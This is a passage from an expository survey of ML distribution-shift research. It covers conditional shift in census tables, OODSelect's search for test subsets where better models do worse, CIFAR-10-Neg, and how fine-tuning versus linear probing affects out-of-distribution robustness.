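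ImageNet-V2, which was not part of the comparison, provides a test of the measures. They indicate that its shift is mainly correlation shift, so methods that do well under diversity shift should lose their advantage on it. ERM reached 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%, the reverse of their order under diversity shift. This is some evidence that the kind of shift affects which method works, though it comes from only four methods on one dataset.

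*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) also found little benefit from methods designed for new domains. These methods clearly beat ERM only when the planted correlation was so strong that ERM did worse than chance once the correlation flipped. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained without the planted feature.

### Conditional shift in tables of people and journeys

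Much of the evidence on conditional shift comes from tabular data, where each example is a row of facts, such as a person's age, job and education. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied five such datasets. Three use US census data on income, changes of address and public health insurance, and the other two cover taxi journeys and road accidents. The researchers trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each, and tested them on data from other states, cities or years.

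To find out how much of a drop in accuracy comes from conditional shift, they used a method by Cai and colleagues. It compares the two distributions on a shared set of inputs, weighted towards those common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The drop then splits into three steps. The first moves from the training inputs to the shared inputs, which is covariate shift. The second keeps the shared inputs but switches from the training data's relationship between inputs and labels to the new data's, which is conditional shift. The third moves from the shared inputs to the new inputs, which is covariate shift again.

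Suppose a model predicts income for office workers and farm workers. Office workers make up 80% of the old data and 20% of the new, so the shared distribution has equal numbers of each. From the old data to the new, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on office workers and from 80% to 70% on farm workers.

| Inputs | Labels | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old state | Old state | 88% | |
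| Shared | Old state | 85% | 3 points (covariate) |
| Shared | New state | 75% | 10 points (conditional) |
| New state | New state | 72% | 3 points (covariate) |

Conditional shift therefore accounts for 10 of the 16 points, or about 63%.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the best version of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They plotted every model's accuracy in the new setting against its ID accuracy. The last row shows a shift they created by changing the mix of ages within California.

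| Task | Shift | Drop in points | Conditional share | R² of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
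| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 in New York | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The trend is clearly stronger in the two settings where covariate shift dominates. The size of the accuracy drop doesn't explain this, since the age shift lowers accuracy more than the move to Hawaii but has a much better fit. Among the other five settings, a larger conditional share doesn't mean a weaker trend; the taxi data have both the largest share and the best fit of the five. The table covers only seven settings, and one of the two dominated by covariate shift is artificial, so it supports a difference between the two groups but not a precise relation between conditional share and fit.

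The team examined 169 pairs of training and test settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In the main analysis, conditional shift accounted for more than half the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. Because the sample excludes pairs with smaller drops, it can't show how common conditional shift is overall.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 pairs of states in three census tasks, explains that under conditional shift, the training data may contain little information about the new distribution. Collecting more of the same data, or fitting it better, may therefore not help.

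### A missing feature

Liu and colleagues suspect that conditional shifts are common in tables because tables leave out facts that affect the label. A photograph usually shows what a person needs to label it, so they expect fewer conditional shifts in image data unless many labels are wrong.

The researchers tested the idea on income in Puerto Rico. They first looked for groups of people for whom models trained on each place gave different predictions, and found mostly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency to the data. This reduced XGBoost's drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1, but didn't noticeably help models in South Dakota.

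In the cow example, showing a model the animal's shape could turn a conditional shift into a covariate one. Adding language ability similarly explained much of the apparent change in how job and education relate to income.

The two places also differ in their mix of labels, which complicates the result. In the study's census data, 58.9% of people in California earn less than $50,000, compared with 89.4% in Puerto Rico. A classifier that always predicted a low income would be right for about 89% of people in Puerto Rico, while XGBoost's accuracy there was 72%, or 80% with English proficiency included. A model can therefore gain accuracy in Puerto Rico just by predicting low incomes more often, which can weaken the trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

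### Why TableShift found a linear trend

TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, seems at first to show the opposite. It has 15 binary classification tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy. Across these tasks and 19 methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Together, ID accuracy and the change in label proportions accounted for 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy.

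However, Liu and colleagues fitted one line for each shift, while the correlation of 0.81 pools all 15 tasks. If models score about 95% ID and 90% OOD on an easy task, and 70% and 65% on a hard one, the pooled points form a rising trend even if the two accuracies are unrelated within each task. A developer choosing a model for one task can't rely on such a trend.

The label mix also changes between tasks but not between models, so it mainly helps explain why some tasks have larger drops than others. A well-tuned tree model's drops range from 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether students at a new school will answer their next question correctly. Methods designed for label shift didn't remove the relation between the drop and the change in label mix. The methods may work poorly, or the label mix may change together with something else, as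 it does in Puerto Rico.

### When a shift exposes reliance on spurious features

A benchmark can test whether models avoid spurious features only if relying on them lowers accuracy after the shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by the same lead author, states such a condition in words: after the shift, the correlation between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio.

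The two-feature cow classifier shows what "sufficiently" means in a simple case. Let the ground score of a cow have mean k and variance v after the shift, compared with 1 and 1 in training. The best ID classifier gives shape and ground equal weight, so its OOD accuracy is Φ((1 + k)/√(1 + v)). A classifier that uses only shape has an accuracy of 84.1% in both distributions. Relying on the ground does harm when the first figure is lower, which happens when

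1 + k < √(1 + v).

| Ground score after the shift | k | v | OOD accuracy of the best ID classifier | Worse than shape alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the signal | 0.5 | 1 | 85.6% | No |
| A fifth of the signal | 0.2 | 1 | 80.2% | Yes |
| Twice the noise variance | 1 | 2 | 87.6% | No |
| Four times the noise variance | 1 | 4 | 81.4% | Yes |
| Reversed | −1 | 1 | 50.0% | Yes |

A shift can therefore weaken a spurious feature considerably and still leave models that use it more accurate than models that don't. On a benchmark with such a shift, a method that ignores the feature would score lower than ERM.

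When the condition holds, the shape-only classifier has lower ID accuracy than the best ID classifier but higher OOD accuracy. Across models that range between these two, OOD accuracy can't keep rising with ID accuracy, so the condition conflicts with a strong positive trend. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* uses this conflict to test existing benchmarks. Only a few of the leading OOD datasets it audited passed. Most showed a linear trend, and the paper concludes that these are misspecified for evaluating robustness to spurious correlations. For future benchmarks, it recommends looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between a feature and the label.

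*Spawrious* (2023) also argues that common domain generalization benchmarks don't set up explicit spurious correlations. For instance, WILDS tests models on satellite images from later years without reversing correlations from the training data. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that a domain's style usually doesn't predict the class in these benchmarks, whereas the background does in Waterbirds.

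### Misspecified benchmarks or rare harm?

Benchmarks with a linear trend may leave out harmful shifts in spurious features, or such shifts may be rare in practice. The audit can't show which is true, because it covers datasets that researchers built, not a random sample of the settings where people use models.

Inferring from a linear trend that a benchmark is misspecified also requires assuming that the models differ enough in how much they rely on the spurious feature. If they all rely on it equally, as the cow classifiers with the same weight on the ground did, out-of-distribution accuracy still rises with in-distribution accuracy even when the spurious correlation fully reverses. In SpurAudio, too, changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy but mostly preserved the ranking of methods. A clean linear trend therefore doesn't show that a benchmark is free of harmful spurious shifts.

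The lack of a linear trend doesn't show that a benchmark contains a spurious feature. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images is a covariate shift that breaks the trend without changing any background, and the weak trends that Liu and colleagues found may come from missing features or a change in the proportions of the labels. Someone who wants to test whether models rely on a particular feature should check directly whether models that ignore it do better after the shift.

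The claim that harmful shifts are rare is most plausible for everyday photographs, where in-distribution accuracy had a close linear relationship with accuracy on rebuilt test sets and on images from other sources. It is much less plausible for medical images and tabular data, because the hospital markers in chest X-rays were already in the images, and conditional shifts caused most of the larger drops in the census and traffic data. Even a benchmark where the two accuracies track each other closely overall may contain harmful cases. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such cases by selecting subsets of a benchmark's test images.

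A developer can therefore make a reasonable first guess about the trend from the kind of shift, but the guess also depends on how the models differ.

| Kind of shift | Pattern to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection procedure repeated | Rising line | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 |
| Covariate shift towards familiar but less common inputs | Usually a rising line | Income, younger to older people |
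| Covariate shift from random noise | Weak trend if models differ in their use of fine detail | CIFAR-10 with equal-variance noise |
| Label shift | Ranking can change if models favour different labels | Income, California to Puerto Rico (mixed with conditional shift) |
| Conditional shift from missing features | Weak or no trend | Severe accidents, California to Oregon |
| Spurious feature reversed, models differ in reliance on it | Falling line | Colored MNIST |
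| Spurious feature changed, models differ mainly in general quality | Rising line with lower OOD accuracy | SpurAudio |
| Features absent from training | No single pattern | Office-Home (rising), Camelyon17 (vertical or falling) |

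## Test sets whose overall trend hides failing subsets

One model can be more accurate than another on a shifted test set overall but less accurate on a large part of it. Suppose model A has 80% in-distribution (ID) accuracy and model B has 90%. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has two parts, with 70% and 30% of the examples.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD, larger part | OOD, smaller part | OOD, overall |
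|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 45% | 73% |

B's overall OOD accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 45% = 73%. On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, B is 6 points above A, although it is 15 points worse on the smaller part. If all errors are equally serious and the mix of examples doesn't change, B is still the better choice. But if the smaller part consists of patients with a particular disease, those patients are better off with A.

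Researchers can look for such a reversal on benchmarks with labelled groups, such as Waterbirds, but most test sets have no group labels. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore developed OODSelect, an algorithm that searches a test set for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

### How OODSelect searches a test set

Salaudeen and colleagues apply the algorithm to one pair of training and test distributions at a time:

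1. Train many models on the ID training data and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Test every model on every OOD example. Record the results in a matrix Z with one row per model and one column per example, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i is right on example j and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fix a subset size S. A selection vector s has a 1 for each chosen example and a 0 for the rest, so model i's accuracy on the subset is (1/S) Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ.
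4. Find the selection with the lowest Pearson correlation between ID accuracy and subset accuracy, both on the probit scale.

A small example has three models and six photographs.

| ID accuracy | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Photo 6 | All six | Photos 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
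| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

Accuracy across all six photographs rises with in-distribution accuracy. With S = 2, the best selection is photographs 5 and 6, where accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

A real test set has far too many subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize

corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

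The second term keeps the total weight close to S. This method doesn't guarantee the best selection, so a test set may contain larger failing subsets than the ones it finds.

A search like this can also pick up coincidences. If the three models in the example had guessed at random between two labels, a quarter of all photographs would have had the same pattern as photograph 5 or photograph 6. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues use 60% of the models to select examples and another 20% to choose the search settings, then report the correlation across the remaining 20%. A pattern that arose by chance in the first group of models would be unlikely to recur in the last.

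### Subsets with a reversed trend

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The image models covered more than 35 architectures, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and some were pretrained. The chest X-ray models classified whether an image showed any abnormal finding. Their training data came from four public collections and the OOD data from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. For Terra Incognita, the researchers trained models on images from three wildlife cameras and tested them on images from a fourth.

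For each test set, the table gives the largest subset they list with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation on the same subset.

| OOD test set | Models | Pearson, full set | Largest subset (share of full set) | Pearson, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
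| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, a plot in the same paper gives slightly different correlations, 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the 55,000-image subset. The correlation is often more strongly negative on smaller subsets. On 30,000 chest X-rays, for example, both the Pearson and the rank correlation are −0.99.

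The two tissue test sets have 129,838 and 146,722 patches, far more than the fourth and fifth hospitals have in Koh and colleagues' split, so they probably come from other hospitals. That may be why their overall trends are much clearer than those Miller and colleagues found.

A few very weak models can have a large effect on a Pearson correlation but much less on a rank correlation. Using rank correlation changes the conclusion for some test sets, although Salaudeen and colleagues say that it doesn't. The rank correlation is positive on the subsets for hospital 5 and PACS. The largest listed subsets on which both correlations are −0.3 or lower have 15,000 patches for hospital 5, about 10% of the test set, and 20 sketches for PACS. On 1,000 wildlife photographs, the Pearson correlation is −0.77 but the rank correlation is only −0.22.

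Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that the positive trend "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the conference proceedings version they write that it "can be" one. The results better support the more cautious wording, because the size of the failing subset varies so much between datasets.

### What a negative correlation leaves open

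MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations don't show this for the largest subsets. On the 55,000 chest X-rays, the correlation between ID accuracy and subset accuracy is −0.46, so ID accuracy accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Models with high ID accuracy tend to do worse on these images, but the model with the highest ID accuracy isn't necessarily among the worst.

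A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose. Suppose each extra point of ID accuracy comes with a loss of 0.1 points on 77% of the X-rays and a gain of 2 points on the other 23%. Overall accuracy on the X-rays then rises by about 0.4 points for each point of ID accuracy. If every model followed this pattern, the correlation on the 77% would be close to −1, yet a model with 10 points more ID accuracy would be only 1 point worse on those X-rays. A hospital would need to know the change in accuracy as well as the correlation to judge the harm.

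### Do the selected examples form a real group?

OODSelect chooses examples because they reverse the trend, so a reversal on those examples isn't surprising in itself. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks to see whether the subsets reflect more than the selection process.

Random subsets of the same sizes as the failing ones were drawn to check whether any small subset would lose the trend. They mostly kept it. The correlation was 0.89 on 1,000 random wildlife photographs, the same as on the full set. Very small random subsets were noisier, with a correlation of only 0.19 on ten chest X-rays.

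The models used for selection and testing could also be too similar. A ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, for example, may make the same unusual mistakes. Assigning each model family entirely to either selection or testing weakened the correlation on chest X-rays but didn't change the conclusion. The reversal therefore isn't specific to one family, although its strength depends partly on which models are compared.

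Salaudeen and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm simply picks the images that look least like the training data. They selected the OOD images farthest from the ID images according to CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The correlation on these images was often positive and sometimes stronger than on random ones, so an unusual appearance is not enough to reverse the trend.

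To check that the selections weren't arbitrary, they measured how much the subsets of different sizes overlapped. The algorithm searches for each size separately, so a subset of 1,000 examples need not lie inside one of 2,000. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of examples in both subsets divided by the number in at least one, and rescaled it so that 0 is the overlap of random subsets and 1 means that each subset contains the next smaller one. The overlap was above the random level on every dataset, so the algorithm tends to select the same examples at different sizes. These examples need not share a feature that a person could name.

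Patient records provide some evidence on that question. The selected chest X-rays differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race, and in how often they showed support devices or "Pleural Other", a category of lung-lining problems. The share with "Pleural Other" was 68% in the subset and 61% overall. The share with no finding was almost the same, at 39% in the subset and 38% overall, so a different mix of labels doesn't explain the reversal. The 68% can't be a share of all the selected X-rays, because 39% of them show no finding, but it may be a share of those with a recorded value for "Pleural Other".

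A difference of 7 points is too small to define the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues also say that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest). But a condition can be more common in the failing subset even if models with better overall performance do better on patients with that condition as a whole. Plotting accuracy on all patients with the condition against ID accuracy would test the claim directly.

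Salaudeen and colleagues contrast the wildlife photographs the algorithm selected, which include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, with those it left out, which show centred bobcats in daylight. They also asked language and vision-language models to describe what set the selected images apart. For Terra Incognita, the descriptions included frost, motion blur and reflections, which could plausibly cause errors. For VLCS, they included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call this method inconsistent and note that many features models use may be impossible to describe in words.

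All these checks use held-out models but not held-out examples. The search needs the correct label of every candidate example and the predictions of hundreds or thousands of models, and it returns a list of examples instead of a rule for classifying new ones. A hospital couldn't use the list to tell whether a new patient belongs to the failing subset. It would first have to find a property that the listed patients share, then check that the trend also reverses on new patients with that property.

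### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

Errors in the test labels could produce the same reversal without any spurious feature. On a task with two labels, a model that correctly classifies an example with a wrong label counts as wrong. If a model's true accuracy on a set of such examples is p, its measured accuracy is 1 − p. On the probit scale,

Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p),

so wrong labels turn a rising line into a falling line with the same fit. The better models really are better on these examples, but their scores are lower.

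The correlation can be negative even if only a small part of the subset is mislabelled. Suppose 5,500 of the 55,000 selected X-rays have wrong labels and every model is right about the other 49,500. If true accuracy on the mislabelled X-rays rises from 70% to 90% as models improve, measured accuracy on the subset falls from 93% to 91%. Across many models, the correlation would be close to −1. The mislabelled X-rays would be about 8% of the full test set. An error rate of this size is possible because many large X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports.

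With more labels, the effect looks different. Suppose there are ten classes and each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong ones. As true accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, measured accuracy on mislabelled images falls from 4.4% to 2.2%. The trend still reverses, but all the scores are very low. They would be higher if the mislabelled images resembled their wrong class, because weaker models would often choose that class.

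Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out label noise and general difficulty by checking the examples that models misclassified most often. The correlation on these examples was usually near zero, not strongly negative. MIT EECS also presents this comparison as a way to separate spurious correlations from examples that are just hard to classify.

The comparison is less informative than it seems. On the 1,000 most misclassified chest X-rays, the correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because every model gets all of them wrong, which leaves no variation in accuracy to produce a trend. On the 7,500 most misclassified, the correlation is −0.44, and on the 500 most misclassified patches from hospital 5 it is −0.51. Mislabelled examples also don't have to be among the most misclassified, since weaker models' predictions will often match a wrong label. Asking radiologists to relabel a sample of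 the selected X-rays would be a better test.

Results from vision-language models give some evidence that wrong labels are not the whole explanation. These models are pretrained on images and text and can classify images "zero-shot", without any training on the task. Models with higher accuracy on the ID data generally also had higher accuracy on the selected OOD examples. The weakest correlations were 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on Terra Incognita, 0.94 on chest X-rays and 1.00 on tissue slides. If the subsets consisted mostly of mislabelled images, the better vision-language models should have scored lower on them too. This argument is weaker for the medical tasks, which have only two labels. A zero-shot model may assign the same label to most of those images, so its score could depend mainly on the proportion of each label.

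Salaudeen and colleagues don't take the positive correlations as evidence that vision-language models are robust to spurious features. The models weren't trained specifically on the ID data, so both sets of images may be out-of-distribution for them. Or their pretraining data may have included these public datasets, which would make both sets in-distribution. Either way, the experiment didn't test the models on the shift it was meant to test.

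### CIFAR-10-Neg

In an earlier study, *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) took more direct precautions against wrong labels. To examine how accuracy on a single image changes as models improve, they plotted the share of models that classify each image correctly against the models' average accuracy on the whole test set. They mostly compared models at different stages of training.

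Accuracy on many individual images rises with a model's average accuracy, but on others it falls over part of the range. For example, one photograph labeled "Dalmatian" also shows a soccer ball. Only the more accurate models recognize the ball, which leads them away from the expected answer. Accuracy falls here because the image has more than one reasonable label, not because the better models rely on a spurious feature.

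To measure how far accuracy on an image falls, Kaplun and colleagues added up all the declines in its curve:

score = ∫₀¹ max(0, −A′(p)) dp,

where A(p) is accuracy on the image among models with average accuracy p, and A′(p) is the slope of that curve. If accuracy on an image rises from 20% to 70% and then falls to 40%, its score is 0.3. If it never falls, the score is 0.

They used this score to build CIFAR-10-Neg, a test set on which networks trained on CIFAR-10 get worse as they improve on CIFAR-10 itself:

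1. Start with the test images of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes.
2. Fine-tune CLIP on CIFAR-10 and keep only the images that it classifies correctly. This should remove most images with wrong or ambiguous labels.
3. Train several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and calculate the score of each remaining image.
4. Keep the 100 images with the highest scores in each class, for a total of 1,000.

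As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these images fell by about 20 points. Selecting the images with ResNet-18 guarantees some decline for that model, but DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, showed the same decline. CINIC-10 as a whole gave one of the cleanest linear trends in the 2021 experiments, so even a clean overall trend can hide a failing subset.

The result also contradicts a simple explanation of the linear trend. Recht and colleagues proposed a model in which each image has a difficulty d, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − d). Under this model, a more skilled classifier is more likely to be right on each image, so accuracy couldn't fall on any subset as skill rises. Kaplun and colleagues also proved that average accuracy on an image can't fall with more data under Bayesian inference if its assumptions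 about the data are correct. They suggest that the declines in real networks may come from mistaken assumptions built into the training method.

The CLIP filter makes wrong labels a less likely explanation for the failures on CIFAR-10-Neg than for those on the OODSelect subsets, although CLIP may sometimes agree with a wrong label. The filter also guarantees that the fully fine-tuned CLIP model scores 100% on CIFAR-10-Neg, so this score isn't evidence that CLIP is robust.

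ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet provide a better comparison because they weren't used to select the images in CIFAR-10-Neg. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with their CIFAR-10 accuracy. Pretraining also nearly eliminated the declines in accuracy on individual images in the CIFAR-10 test set. CINIC-10 takes many of its images from ImageNet, so the pretraining data may have included some of the CIFAR-10-Neg images. Such overlap less easily explains the improvement on the CIFAR-10 test set, whose images come from a different collection.

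## Fine-tuning that raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers robustness

Pretraining on ImageNet removed the decline on CIFAR-10-Neg. Developers usually adapt a pretrained model by fine-tuning, which trains all its weights further on data for a specific task. This raises ID accuracy on the task but can make the model less robust.

To find out when this happens, researchers test a single model on ID and OOD data at intervals during fine-tuning and plot the two accuracies against each other. "ID" here refers to the distribution of the fine-tuning data, even though the model was pretrained on other data.

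As fine-tuning raises in-distribution accuracy, OOD accuracy can fall, or it can rise by less than the trend among ordinary models predicts. In the second case, the model becomes more accurate on both kinds of data but loses effective robustness, the amount by which its OOD accuracy exceeds that trend.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned some on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, and fine-tuned others on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The pretraining data ranged from ImageNet to JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

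On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the effective robustness of pretrained networks peaked partway through fine-tuning and vanished by the end, while in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy both kept rising. Networks trained from random initial weights had no significant effective robustness at any point. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, a pretrained network lost only part of its effective robustness after the peak.

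Effective robustness peaked higher for larger networks, for larger and more varied pretraining data, and for fine-tuning on difficult examples. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep it until the end of training, but none worked at high in-distribution accuracy.

Near the peak, a network's mistakes also differ from those of ordinary models. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 10% of these, or 237 images. By the end of fine-tuning, its errors were much more like those of ordinary models. Andreassen and colleagues inspected the 237 images and found nothing in common among them, so this result doesn't show that the network had avoided a particular spurious feature.

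### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

To classify a photograph zero-shot, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest match. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compared a large CLIP model before and after training on ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Test images | Zero-shot | Only the last layer trained | All weights trained |
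|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Training all the weights raised ID accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered average OOD accuracy by 4.8. Training only the last layer raised ID accuracy nearly as much and lowered OOD accuracy by less than a point. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), had already reported that adapting the model raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points and slightly lowered average accuracy on shifted data.

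Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose, but the gain hides a loss of effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues' line for ordinary models is

logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896.

The ordinary trend predicts an out-of-distribution accuracy of 64.7% for a model with zero-shot CLIP's in-distribution accuracy, but zero-shot CLIP scored 5.8 points higher. For the fully fine-tuned model, the trend predicts 76.9%, almost exactly what the model scored. Fine-tuning therefore made CLIP more accurate on this test set but removed its advantage over the trend.

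CLIP's robustness doesn't come from captions alone. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), CLIP models trained on ImageNet images with captions roughly followed the same trends as ordinary classifiers trained on those images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found no effective robustness in such models. It also found that CLIP models pretrained on other data lost some effective robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet but kept a significant amount.

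### Fine-tuning compared with linear probing

Linear probing trains only a new last layer on the frozen features of a pretrained model. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared it with fine-tuning on ten shifts. They also tested the two in sequence, a procedure known as LP-FT:

1. Train a new last layer on the frozen features.
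2. Starting from that layer, fine-tune all the weights.

The settings for every method were chosen using ID validation data. Each cell in the table gives accuracies for fine-tuning, linear probing and LP-FT, in that order. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the training and OOD data have the same labels but contain different kinds of object. For example, the bears in the training data are black bears and sloth bears, while those in the OOD data are brown bears and polar bears.

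| Shift | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 91.8 / 97.5 | 92.3 / 82.7 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 97.3 / 91.8 / 97.5 | 82.4 / 85.1 / 90.7 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 / 90.6 / 93.7 | 60.7 / 63.2 / 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 97.1 / 96.5 / 97.8 | 77.8 / 82.2 / 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 84.5 / 89.4 / 91.6 | 55.5 / 79.7 / 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 56.5 / 49.1 / 51.8 | 32.0 / 36.6 / 36.8 |
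| ImageNet to four shifted sets (average) | 81.7 / 79.7 / 81.7 | 48.1 / 58.1 / 60.6 |
| Average over six ID datasets and ten shifts | 85.1 / 82.9 / 85.7 | 59.3 / 66.2 / 68.9 |

On average, fine-tuning was 2.2 points more accurate than linear probing on ID data and 6.9 points less accurate on OOD data. Its OOD accuracy was higher only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two rebuilt test sets. A developer choosing between these two methods by ID accuracy would usually have picked the one with lower OOD accuracy.

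Adding LP-FT changes the result of that choice, because LP-FT has the highest average accuracy both ID and OOD. Its OOD accuracy was the highest on every shift except Entity-30, where linear probing was 0.9 points better, a difference within the margin of error. Whether ID accuracy is a good guide to OOD accuracy can therefore depend on which methods are compared, even on the same datasets.

Stopping fine-tuning earlier did not close the gap in OOD accuracy between fine-tuning and linear probing. When Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

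### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the gap with a two-layer linear network. The first layer, a matrix B, turns an input x into features Bx. The last layer, a vector v, turns the features into a prediction vᵀBx. For a training example with the correct output y, the squared loss is (vᵀBx − y)², and its gradient with respect to B is

2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ.

A step of gradient descent therefore changes the features of another input u by a multiple of v(xᵀu). If u is perpendicular to every training input, xᵀu is always zero and the features of u never change. But the last layer does change, and the network applies it to every input. This creates a mismatch called feature distortion, in which the last layer is suited to the new features of ID inputs, but inputs in directions absent from the training data still have their old features.

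For example, suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and x₂ is always zero in the ID data. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by v. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns v = 1, which gives the correct output everywhere. Fine-tuning changes both v and b₁ but leaves b₂ at 1. With very small steps, v changes in proportion to b₁ and b₁ changes in proportion to v, with the same factor, so v² − b₁² stays constant. Training stops when vb₁ = 1 and every ID prediction is correct.

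| Initial v | Final v | Final b₁ | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | x₁ + 0.79x₂ |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | x₁ + 1.82x₂ |
| 1 (from linear probing) | 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ |

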